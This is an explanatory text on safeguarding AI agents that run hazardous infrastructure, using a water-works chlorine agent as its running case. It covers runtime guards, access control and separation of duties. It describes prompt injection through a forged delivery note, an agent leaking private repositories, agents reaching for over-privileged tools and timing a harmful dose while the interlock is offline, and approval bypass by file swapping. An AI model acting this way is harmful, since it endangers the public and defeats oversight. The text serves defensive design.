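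ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for the design, chiefly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM, an international standards body, lists this edition as active. The standard's version of the design adds an "input manager", which checks data from unproven sources before the monitor uses them, for example by testing whether separate measurements are physically consistent. Designers first set bounds that the aircraft must never cross, then derive from them the threshold at which the monitor acts. The protection covers only problems that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle.

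The standard allows the monitor to hand control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again. It also allows a person, such as a pilot, to be either the one the monitor guards against or the one who takes over.

### How early the interlock has to trip

The interlock at the water works also needs a margin between the point where it acts and the point where harm begins. It trips at 2 mg/L, and the water is unsafe above 5 mg/L. Shutting off the chlorine takes 7 minutes from the trip, and the level can go on rising throughout. In the worst case:

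peak level = trip point + 7 × fastest rise per minute

If the pump can raise the level by 0.2 mg/L a minute, the peak is 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 mg/L, which is safe. If it can raise the level by 1 mg/L a minute, the peak is 2 + 7 = 9 mg/L, even though the interlock has worked as designed.

| Fastest rise the pump can cause (mg/L a minute) | Peak with the trip point at 2 mg/L | Highest trip point that keeps the peak to 5 mg/L |
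|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | None |

If the level rose by 0.6 mg/L a minute, the trip point would have to be so close to the normal dose of 0.5 mg/L that ordinary fluctuations might stop the pump. At 1 mg/L a minute, no trip point would be low enough, because the level would climb from 0.5 to 5 mg/L in four and a half minutes, less time than the shut-off takes. To keep the trip point at 2 mg/L, the works would need to cut the shut-off time to 3 minutes or fit a pump that cannot raise the level by more than about 0.43 mg/L a minute.

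These figures assume an accurate analyser. If it reads 20% too low, the interlock trips only when the true level reaches 2.5 mg/L, and the level peaks at 3.9 mg/L even with the slow pump.

The safe trip point therefore depends on how fast the AI's actuator can raise the dose. Engineers could easily overlook this when an AI agent takes over from people. Operators who raise the dose in small steps may never use the pump's full speed, so an unsuitable trip point can seem safe for years. An agent might use the full speed on its first bad command. Engineers should calculate the trip point from the fastest rise the hardware allows, unless a limit that the agent cannot change keeps the rise slower. They should also recalculate it when they install a faster pump, even if the agent and the interlock have not changed. If the dose could rise by 1 mg/L a minute, the present interlock could not prevent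 the harm, so it would no longer count as a protection layer.

### Guards in service

A monitor and fallback controller saved a human pilot in May 2016, when a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had introduced less than two years earlier, could act without him. It predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

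A single rescue cannot show how often the system fails or acts needlessly. The danger, an imminent collision with the ground, was also unusually easy to define. The case is still relevant to AI because the system did not rely on any understanding of the pilot and would have acted the same way if software had been flying badly.

The Boeing 777 uses a more gradual version of the idea. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A backup controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha described the arrangement in 2008. The 777 is supposed to stay within the conditions in which the backup could keep it stable, so that the backup can always take over.

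DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used similar layers with a learned model in the data-centre cooling system that Google announced in 2018. The model ran in the cloud, and the local control system checked its settings before acting on them. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary automation then ran the cooling by fixed rules. This is close to what the water works needs, but cooling is a slow process that ordinary instruments measure well, and a cooling failure is less dangerous than contaminated drinking water.

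### What functional-safety standards say

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems, such as interlocks, that must act correctly to prevent harm. Its general standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508, which the National Academies call "horizontal" because it covers a technology across industries. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, belongs to the same family. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Its table of software techniques lists AI fault correction as not recommended for all but the lowest of the four safety grades. That entry predates most of the models engineers now want to use.

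ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes between AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, AI outside the function that can affect it, and AI that designers have kept fully separate from it. It also addresses whether existing safety standards can cover the particular AI technology. The water works' agent would fall into the second category, because each of its errors may force the interlock to act.

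A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A plant owner who wanted to put a learned model inside the interlock would therefore have had few settled requirements to follow. The National Academies concluded that machine-learning components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical methods give rare events too little weight and nobody can guarantee that the components will perform equally well in all conditions.

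### Dangers that nobody wrote down

A guard enforces only the limits that its designers gave it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern airliner accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace software-related accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the analysis behind them. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of a fault in a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow.

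The interlock at the water works only limits high doses, so it does nothing if the agent stops adding chlorine. When it trips, it stops the pump, which prevents an overdose but is safe only briefly, because after a while the town would receive water that may contain live germs. A circular saw can safely stay off, but the water works needs a plain fallback controller to hold the dose at 0.5 mg/L after the interlock has cut off the agent. ASTM similarly distinguishes recovery functions that fail safe from those that keep the system functioning.

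Commands that are safe individually can also cause harm in combination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier monitors for self-driving vehicles mostly deal with immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. Its framework checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Similarly, an agent could keep every dose below the 2 mg/L trip point and still use up the chlorine before the next delivery. A rule about stock levels would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

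Dangers are harder to anticipate when the AI's task is wider. Engineers can study a single job to find its dangers, but they cannot know everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards and internal monitors "may prove inadequate" against failures that advanced language models trigger. This is a serious limit on their argument, and it favours giving an agent a narrow job. An agent that only sets a dose, for example, has one output, and engineers can define numerically which doses are unsafe.

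### Guards that need AI to see

The interlock does not need AI because an instrument measures chlorine directly. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is equally easy to guard, because ordinary navigation equipment can locate it and ordinary guidance can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems *assuredly guarded*. But if a self-driving car's guard depends on machine learning to perceive pedestrians, road markings and other people's intentions, the guard has the same weakness it was supposed to protect against.

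The guard may rely on the same perception data as the main controller. It can then verify that a manoeuvre avoids every known object and still let the car hit a person the perception system missed.

Perception can fail over several seconds, as it did in a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018. An Uber test car first detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and later switched between "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never worked out her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car combined its sensor data particularly poorly and that later systems do better, but nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for the better methods.

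Simple collision detection with emergency braking is a crude guard that can work without identifying an obstacle as a bicycle or a box, but it covers only some dangers. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing automatic braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions.

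Designers could instead fit several simple guards, each suited to one setting, such as traffic jams or open motorways. Something must then detect the setting and choose the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI. The National Academies warn that if the detector relies on machine learning, its mistakes can also threaten safety. Detecting unfamiliar situations is also uncertain, because a learned model tends to represent only the features its training task required, so it may treat a new kind of object as a familiar one.

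Sometimes it is better to change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own closed track so that it does not need to recognise cyclists. Process plants can usually measure the dangerous quantity directly, but they lose that advantage if they connect the interlock to an AI model's estimate instead.

### Needless trips

A guard that trips early enough to prevent every accident will sometimes trip when nothing is wrong. Emergency braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, and at the water works each false trip interrupts treatment. Frequent false trips also tempt staff to raise the guard's limit or switch it off.

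The main controller also has to take its guard into account. It may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe but avoid it because it would trigger the emergency brakes. This sacrifices some of the AI's better performance, and designers have to develop the controller and its guard together without making them so alike that both fail at once.

Nuclear plants place a milder intervention, called a *limitation system*, between normal control and shutdown. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, this system brings conditions back into range while the plant keeps operating, and the shutdown system acts only if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, but the limitation system almost certainly means that it acts less often. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, so having fewer of them makes a strict limit easier to accept.

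They suggest the same ladder for AI. Suppose a self-driving car's main system identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard cannot identify the object and will brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate safety system, which also treats the object as an unknown obstruction, could change lanes well before that. This system can use AI because the car does not depend on it to prevent the crash.

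The equivalent at the water works would be a limiter that prevents the dose from rising quickly but leaves the pump running. If it capped the rise at 0.2 mg/L a minute and the agent could not override it, it would also make the 2 mg/L trip point safe.

The same monitoring equipment can give early warning of trouble. If a car should keep at least one metre from pedestrians, a breach of that margin harms nobody, but repeated breaches suggest a dirty sensor or a flaw in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby call such measures *safety performance indicators*. The water works could count how often the level passes 1 mg/L, which should be rare, and investigate if it happens often, long before the interlock trips.

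### Handing the plant back to people

Many fallback plans end with a person taking over manually. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the situations it cannot handle. The person who takes over is therefore likely to be out of practice when the task is unusually hard.

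An operator who is skilled with the controls can still take the wrong action if they misunderstand the plant. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England, in which 47 people died. A fan blade had broken in the left engine of a Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models of the 737, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut that engine down, even though several instruments correctly showed that the fault was in the left one. These pilots were trained and had been flying the aircraft all along, whereas an operator who has spent months watching an AI agent set the dose may have an even more outdated picture of how the plant responds.

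Automatic protection does not always remove the need for such people. A complete nuclear shutdown, for example, can require expert operators to intervene after the automatic system has started it. At the water works, the fixed-dose controller would give staff some time, but it cannot adapt if the quality of the incoming water changes suddenly. Somebody would then have to test the water and choose a dose.

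The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and cybersecurity. It argues that operational resilience, the ability to keep operating through a disruption, must become a central aim of US policy on AI security, because attackers now use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Such an attack could disable the agent and the ordinary controllers together, leaving only manual operation.

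A works can test how long it could manage without the agent by switching it off on an ordinary day, dosing by hand through several shift changes, and recording any shortages of staff, instruments or knowledge. Regular tests also keep staff in practice. The agent presumably sets the dose better on most days, so the tests reduce efficiency somewhat, and a safety case that names "manual control" as its fallback should account for that loss.

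## Limiting what an AI agent can read, change and delegate

The interlock at the water works protects the town only if the AI agent cannot raise the interlock's trip point. Whether it can depends on access control, the part of a computer system that determines what each account may read or change. Good access control blocks a forbidden command before it reaches any equipment.

### Permissions by role

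Most organisations use *role-based access control*. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as operator or maintenance technician, and assigns people to roles. An operator at the works may read the measurements and change the dose, while a technician may calibrate the analysers and adjust the interlock. When someone changes jobs, the administrator swaps one role for another instead of reviewing hundreds of permissions.

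A role has to include every permission the job might require, so most of them go unused on any given day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Companies tolerate the excess because issuing every employee new permissions for every task would take too long.

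This arrangement suits agents badly because one agent often does several jobs. If the works also asks the chlorine agent to order supplies and email a weekly report, its role grows to include purchasing and email, and it keeps that access while it sets the dose. It can then combine permissions that are harmless separately. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a reported attack in which malicious text in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them, with the user's access token permitting every step.

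Agents also pass work to other agents, which may receive more access than their share of the job needs. Many agents use the credentials of the person who started them, so they can do whatever that person can do, and the log may not show whether the person or the agent took a given action.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that agents bring this old problem back, because the person making the request, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the action may all be separate.

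Suppose the chlorine agent reads suppliers' delivery notes to learn the strength of each batch. Suppliers can file notes but have no permission to change the dose. Someone forges a note that describes a new batch as five times the usual strength and instructs the agent to lower the dose setting from 0.5 to 0.1 mg/L. The agent does so, but the batch is actually the usual strength, so the town's water gets a fifth of the chlorine it needs. The interlock doesn't respond to low doses, and access control doesn't block the change because the agent's account is genuine and has permission to make it.

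This is also an example of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. They think the system should check at each tool call whether the source of the request had the authority to make it.

The works can't just tell the agent to ignore delivery notes, because a stronger batch would call for a lower setting. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an attack from a useful update by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. By that test, a supplier's note could justify asking the laboratory to measure the batch, but not a fivefold cut in the dose.

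### Narrowing the agent's access

Engineers can limit an agent at several levels, from which tools it can see to how long its credentials last. The table shows how each level applies to the chlorine agent.

| What the works limits | Setting for the chlorine agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Sensor readings, delivery records and the dose setting; no email and no interlock settings | The agent misuses a tool it has |
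| Calls within each tool | Reading delivery records but not editing them; reading and writing the dose setting | The agent writes a wrong dose |
| Arguments of a call | One pump, and only doses within the usual range | The dose is wrong but within the range |
| Data that come back | The batch number and strength, without the supplier's free text | The strength figure is false |
| What a sub-agent inherits | Delivery records only | The sub-agent returns a misleading answer |
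| Life of the credential | 20 minutes, after which a separate program must renew it | The agent does harm within 20 minutes |

The limit on arguments would have stopped the forged note from doing much damage, because a dose of 0.1 mg/L is well below the usual range. It also wouldn't have depended on judging whether the note was genuine. Such limits are much harder to write for an email or a piece of code.

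Removing free text from delivery records closes the route the instruction took to the agent. The forger could still enter a false strength in the proper field, so the works would need an independent measurement before acting on a large change.

The 20-minute credential follows an illustrative rule from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. The rule divides 60 minutes by a weight based on the permission's power, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Read permission therefore lasts an hour, write permission 20 minutes and administer permission less than seven minutes. A time limit helps most with occasional tasks, such as a monthly calibration, where the permission would otherwise sit unused for weeks. The chlorine agent needs its write permission all day, so it would keep renewing it. The works can still cut the agent off at each renewal, provided the fallback controller then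 takes over the dosing.

### Microsoft's agents read while fixed programs write

Microsoft engineers describe a working version of these limits in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The system governs more than 20 agents that help run the company's cloud network across hundreds of data centres. Each request goes through checks on platform membership, tool, function, arguments and circumstances, such as whether there is an active incident, and the system refuses the request if any check fails.

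The system also deals with borrowed identity. Each request carries the identities of both the agent and the person it acts for, and it succeeds only if both have the permission and the circumstances allow it:

access = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the circumstances allow

At the water works, the rule would stop an office clerk from using the chlorine agent to change the dose, because the clerk lacks that permission. It would also stop a technician from using the agent to adjust the interlock, because the agent lacks that permission. But if an operator had started the agent, the rule would not stop an attacker from changing the dose through data the agent reads, such as the forged delivery note, because both the operator and the agent are allowed to change the dose.

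It also needs a person with an active session, which Malik and colleagues list as a problem for incidents outside working hours. An agent that sets chlorine levels at 3 a.m. would therefore need its own identity.

Microsoft's agents may not write to the core platform or to network devices, though the access matrix lets them write to monitoring systems and office tools. When an agent decides that a device needs changing, it starts a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have already written, reviewed and tested. Similarly, the agent at the water works would choose among a few tested moves, such as a small step up or down, instead of setting the dose freely. It would still have real power, because it could cause everything that the playbooks it can start do.

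Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months and say the system blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts it detected. It wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations. Agents regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated capabilities, which is a good reason to deny anything not explicitly allowed.

These are the company's own figures, with no comparison system. "No unauthorised writes" is also a low bar for safety, because a write still counts as authorised when an agent starts an approved playbook for a bad reason.

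### Permissions sized to the task

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents make it practical to divide permissions much more finely. Working out a person's permissions for each task takes another person's time, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions in a fraction of a second.

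To test this, Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model learned from 500 tasks and then predicted the permissions needed for the other 100. The agent received a permission only if its department's role included it and the model predicted that the task needed it.

Each of the 15 permissions counted for one to three points according to its danger, so an agent with all of them held 31 points. Department roles alone removed 27.9 per cent of those points on average, while roles and task predictions together removed 84.4 per cent.

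The second figure overstates the system's performance because it also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 per cent of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld something necessary in only 11 per cent of tasks but granted something unnecessary in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model.

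All the test tasks were legitimate and came from the same six departments as the training tasks, so the experiment does not show how the system would perform against an attacker or in an unfamiliar department.

### Does text make the problem easier?

Noyan is right that each decision takes little effort when the task is written down, but people can also receive their tasks in writing. Hazardous plants have long issued written permits for single jobs, such as welding near a tank, and someone has to work out what each job involves. Software can do this faster for an agent, but it still has to do it correctly.

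Christodorescu and colleagues show how quickly limiting an agent's permissions becomes difficult. A user asks an agent to post the comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open one page and write in one box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the software must work out new permissions while the agent's memory contains text that strangers may have written. Wiping the memory would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

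Requests in a plant can be even vaguer. An operator might tell an agent to keep the chlorine steady overnight without saying whether it may restart a faulty analyser. The agent may not discover the fault until 2 a.m., long after the predictor has set its permissions. An attacker who can alter the task description could exploit the predictor more directly, since Noyan expects it to grant too much access when the description is poisoned.

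Wrong refusals also create work. At the rate in Noyan's test, an agent doing 20 tasks a day would lack a permission it needed for four or five of them. Each time, the task fails or a person has to grant more access. People who get many such requests tend to approve them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

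The chlorine agent hardly needs task-sized permissions, because its task never changes. An engineer can write a short list of permissions once and check it carefully. A general assistant would benefit far more. Text makes it practical to fit an agent's permissions to each task, but the method is least reliable for a general assistant, because its requests are the hardest to interpret.

### Agents that reach for the stronger tool

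Even with a sensible set of permissions, an agent may use more power than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent had five turns to complete a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools were ordinary, and three had broader access or skipped a safeguard. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would work.

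Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for three others.

Models chose powerful tools in large part because ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the outset in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Of the two models trained this way, one improved slightly and the other got worse. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing powerful tools to 27 per cent, which is still high.

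In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later ran the same scenarios on eight models. They tried labelling each tool with its level of privilege, instructing the model to prefer the least powerful tool, and doing both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the effect of each change.

| Help given to the model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
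|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved how often the model used a powerful tool early, mostly because it tried all three ordinary tools first. It still switched to a powerful tool afterwards, when it could have retried an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues' measure does not count these late switches, so it understates how often agents use powerful tools they don't need.

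Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5 per cent of scenarios, but it finished just 19.9 per cent of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, but operators of a plant with a working fallback controller may want the agent to stop and report.

The tools were simulated, and real agents rarely have six interchangeable ways to do a job. Still, temporary errors are common in industrial networks. If the chlorine agent's usual dosing command timed out, it might try an engineering tool that writes directly to the pump and bypasses the controller's limits. The works can prevent this by not giving the agent that tool. Labels and instructions are more useful for agents that sometimes need the more powerful tool.

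### Combinations and delegation

Designers can also forbid combinations of permissions. One of Noyan's rules removes web access from an agent that can read a database, except in a department that needs both. When Noyan applied three such rules to whole department roles, without the task predictions, they blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two conflicting permissions, but the role contained both. Checking for the combination only when an agent tries to use the second permission should avoid this, though Noyan has not tested it.

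Such a check must take past access into account, because an agent could read private data, give up its permission to read, and then ask for permission to publish. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose keeping a record, for each session, of the kinds of access the agent has had, even after the permission expires. Sub-agents share their parent's record and its limited budget for extra access, so an agent cannot get around a rule by splitting the work. The scheme would obstruct some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, and it has only been simulated on an illustrative example.

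Their example uses Meta's "Rule of Two", which forbids an agent from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to communicate externally or change things. The rule works well against data theft, but it would not have stopped the forged delivery note, because the chlorine agent had only untrusted input and the power to change the dose. A plant needs a stricter version, in which an agent that has read outside text cannot change a hazardous setting without a further check.

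A similar problem arises when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user to the organisation that runs the agent, then to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tool. In a well-formed system, authority shrinks at each handover. They reviewed 89 sources and name limits on combined permissions as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Least autonomy

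In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes *least autonomy*, under which reviewers consider both what an agent can access itself and what it could bring about through other agents. For example, an agent may be unable to open a confidential file but able to approve another agent's request to open it. A list of the first agent's own permissions may not show that power.

The method turns this into a map of influence:

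1. Draw the organisation as a tree, with the whole company at the top and individual resources at the bottom.
2. Look for places where agents meet. Agent A can influence agent B if A can write something that B reads. If the two can exchange messages, influence runs both ways, because a reply can also carry instructions.
3. Score each link by how far apart the two agents' permissions lie in the tree, and keep the links that reach a threshold set by the organisation.
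4. Follow the remaining links from each agent and add up the permissions of every agent it can reach.

The distance between two permissions is *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1). Here *D* is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both of the resources they cover, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that reflects the resources' sensitivity. Suppose a purchasing agent in the office writes delivery records that the chlorine agent reads. Only the company as a whole contains both the office and the plant, so *D* is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. For two devices in the chlorine room, which is two levels below the company as a whole, *D* is 2 and the distance is between 0.03 and 0.06.

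This ranking makes sense for office systems, where an agent that connects two departments can do unexpected damage, but it fits a plant less well. The most dangerous pair of permissions at the water works is control of the dose and control of the interlock, and both are in the chlorine room. Parisel's formula would give this pair a low score because the two permissions are close together. Parisel does say that the distance measures how widely permissions spread, not how severe an action is, so a plant would have to list its dangerous local combinations separately. Parisel gives a worked example but reports no trial on working agents.

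The broader idea is useful even without the formula. If the chlorine agent can message a maintenance agent that can adjust the interlock, removing the interlock from the chlorine agent's own tools does not fully separate control from protection.

### The same permission in more capable hands

Each permission covers a single action, but harm often results from a sequence of actions. Malik and colleagues describe an agent's effective capability as the product of its tools and its reasoning, which makes the limits of its permissions harder to predict. With ten permitted actions, an agent can form 100,000 five-step sequences. A weak agent will find few of the useful ones, but a more capable agent can search further and may find a harmful sequence, either because an attacker steers it there or because the sequence is a shortcut to its goal.

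Read access that seems harmless can make an agent's other permissions more dangerous. At the water works, for example, a capable agent could use the maintenance calendar to work out when technicians will take the interlock out of service for testing. If it also has permission to control dosing, it could release a large dose at that time, when there would be one fewer layer of protection.

More capable agents may also make fewer ordinary mistakes, which would make the same permission less risky. But the evidence on whether they show more restraint is mixed. In the rerun of the 544 scenarios, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool too early more often (63.4 per cent) than the smaller Qwen3-8B (56.6 per cent).

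Noyan's best argument for strict limits is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons. This holds only if the agent has no other way to do what the credential allows. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point to credentials hidden in tools, old tokens that tool servers have kept, and other programs that could act as confused deputies. They say their most demanding assumption is that every route passes through the access system. A more capable agent is more likely to find a route the designers missed. When the works installs a new model, it should therefore review the agent's permissions, just as it recalculates the interlock's trip point when it fits a faster pump.

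## Separating proposal, approval, execution and audit

The AI agent at the water works needs some way to change the chlorine dose, so removing unneeded permissions leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Separation of duties splits the remaining permission so that the agent may only propose a dose, while other parts of the system approve or reject the proposal, carry it out and check the record.

### From ledgers to software

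David Clark and David Wilson explained how a computer could enforce such a split in "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies" (1987). Military computer security mainly restricted who could read secret information. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error in their records, which requires controlling who can change them.

In their model, nobody edits important data directly. Users run programs that someone has checked and certified, and the computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Four of the rules are useful for AI agents:

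- Whoever certifies a program may not run it.
- Every program writes to an append-only log, which users can add to but not alter, with enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened.
- A program that receives unchecked input, such as text typed at a keyboard, must turn it into a valid record or reject it.
- Separate procedures check that the data are still correct, as auditors do when they compare the books with the outside world.

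An AI agent's output is best treated as unchecked input. The agent can propose any change, but only a certified program can execute it.

The Clark-Wilson model depends on careful certification, which is hard to keep up when programs change often. Its rules also exclude some systems that work well in practice. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duty, but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. They also describe a commercial policy of *dynamic separation*, under which two clerks may each enter and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment they entered.

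NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to match. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation but gives one firm example, that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit. At the water works, the engineer who writes the rules for changing the dose should therefore be unable to edit the log. AC-5 refers to individuals and roles, whereas the neighbouring control on least privilege also mentions processes that act for users. An organisation that applies AC-5 to AI agents must decide for itself when two agents are really separate.

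### One dose change in four steps

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports broad consensus that a model should not authorise its own actions. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system on this principle for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. Its four roles are a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The policy gate is ordinary software outside the AI model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or escalate each proposed action.

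Suppose the water entering the works becomes dirtier, and the agent wants to raise the dose from 0.5 to 0.6 mg/L.

1. **The agent proposes.** It files a record that names the pump, the present dose, the new dose and the time when the proposal expires. It has no connection to the pump's controller.
2. **The gate decides.** It compares the record with its rules. A dose of 0.6 mg/L is within the usual range, so the gate allows it. It would hold a dose of 1.2 mg/L until two operators agreed, and it would refuse 6 mg/L outright.
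3. **The executor acts.** It confirms that the approval is genuine and matches the order, sends the new set-point to the controller and records the result.
4. **The auditor reads the log.** It looks for dose changes without an approval, approvals that nobody used and requests that nobody answered.

The split exists only if the agent has no other route to the controller, such as an old login. The executor should also be as simple as possible, because it holds the permission the agent no longer has. *L3M* (2026) describes another system for running agents, which applies a similar rule to programs that agents write. No party both writes a program and runs it, and each approval specifies the exact version.

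Engineers also have to choose where to put the gate. According to Surapani and colleagues, a gate close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decisions, while one close to the equipment is harder to bypass but may lack the reason for a requested change. The water works could put a gate near the agent to check the reason for a change and also enforce a fixed dose range in the controller.

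The gates check only the order, so the interlock is still needed to check the water. If the analyser reads low, the agent may propose a series of small increases that each pass the gate's check.

### What makes an approval valid

The proposal has to be a structured record. If the agent could write "bring the chlorine up a little, as agreed", the gate would have to interpret the sentence. Simple rules may miss a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording, and a language model interpreting the request could be misled. With a separate field for the new dose, the gate only has to compare two numbers. The agent can still give a false reason in a valid record.

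An approval must also cover exactly what will run. Software can check this with a *digest*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The digest changes if even one character of the file does. The gate stores the digest of the approved order, and the executor recalculates it just before acting and compares the two. Without this check, the agent could get approval for 0.6 mg/L and then change the order to 6.0 mg/L.

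Jing's first version took a digest of the agent's stated intention but not of the file that would carry it out, so the file could be swapped after approval. In two of seven tests, a swapped file deleted a decoy file. After the repair, no swapped file ran in any of the seven. In a larger set of 31 cases of tampering and misused approvals, checking the file just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

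Each approval should work only once. If the agent could use an approval to "raise the dose by 0.1 mg/L" five times, the dose would climb from 0.5 to 1.0 mg/L. Reusing an approval for a fixed dose of 0.6 mg/L is also risky, because next week's water may not need that dose. Approvals therefore also need an expiry time. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse approvals, and making them single-use raised this to 100 per cent. The executor itself records each approval it uses, so a lost message elsewhere cannot leave a used approval valid.

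The agent must not have write access to the gate, its rules or the log. Otherwise the agent, or an attacker controlling it, could widen the permitted range, propose a dose inside the new range and then delete the evidence. Jing saw this boundary fail during a test with some protections switched off, when two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file.

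Finally, an unanswered request must count as refused. In Jing's system, such a request expires after a fixed time and is logged as denied, without attributing the decision to any person. If silence counted as consent, the agent could get a dose approved by asking when the operators were busy. The gate should also refuse requests if its rules are missing or damaged. This is hard to achieve; when Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it failed safely in only 87.5 per cent of cases.

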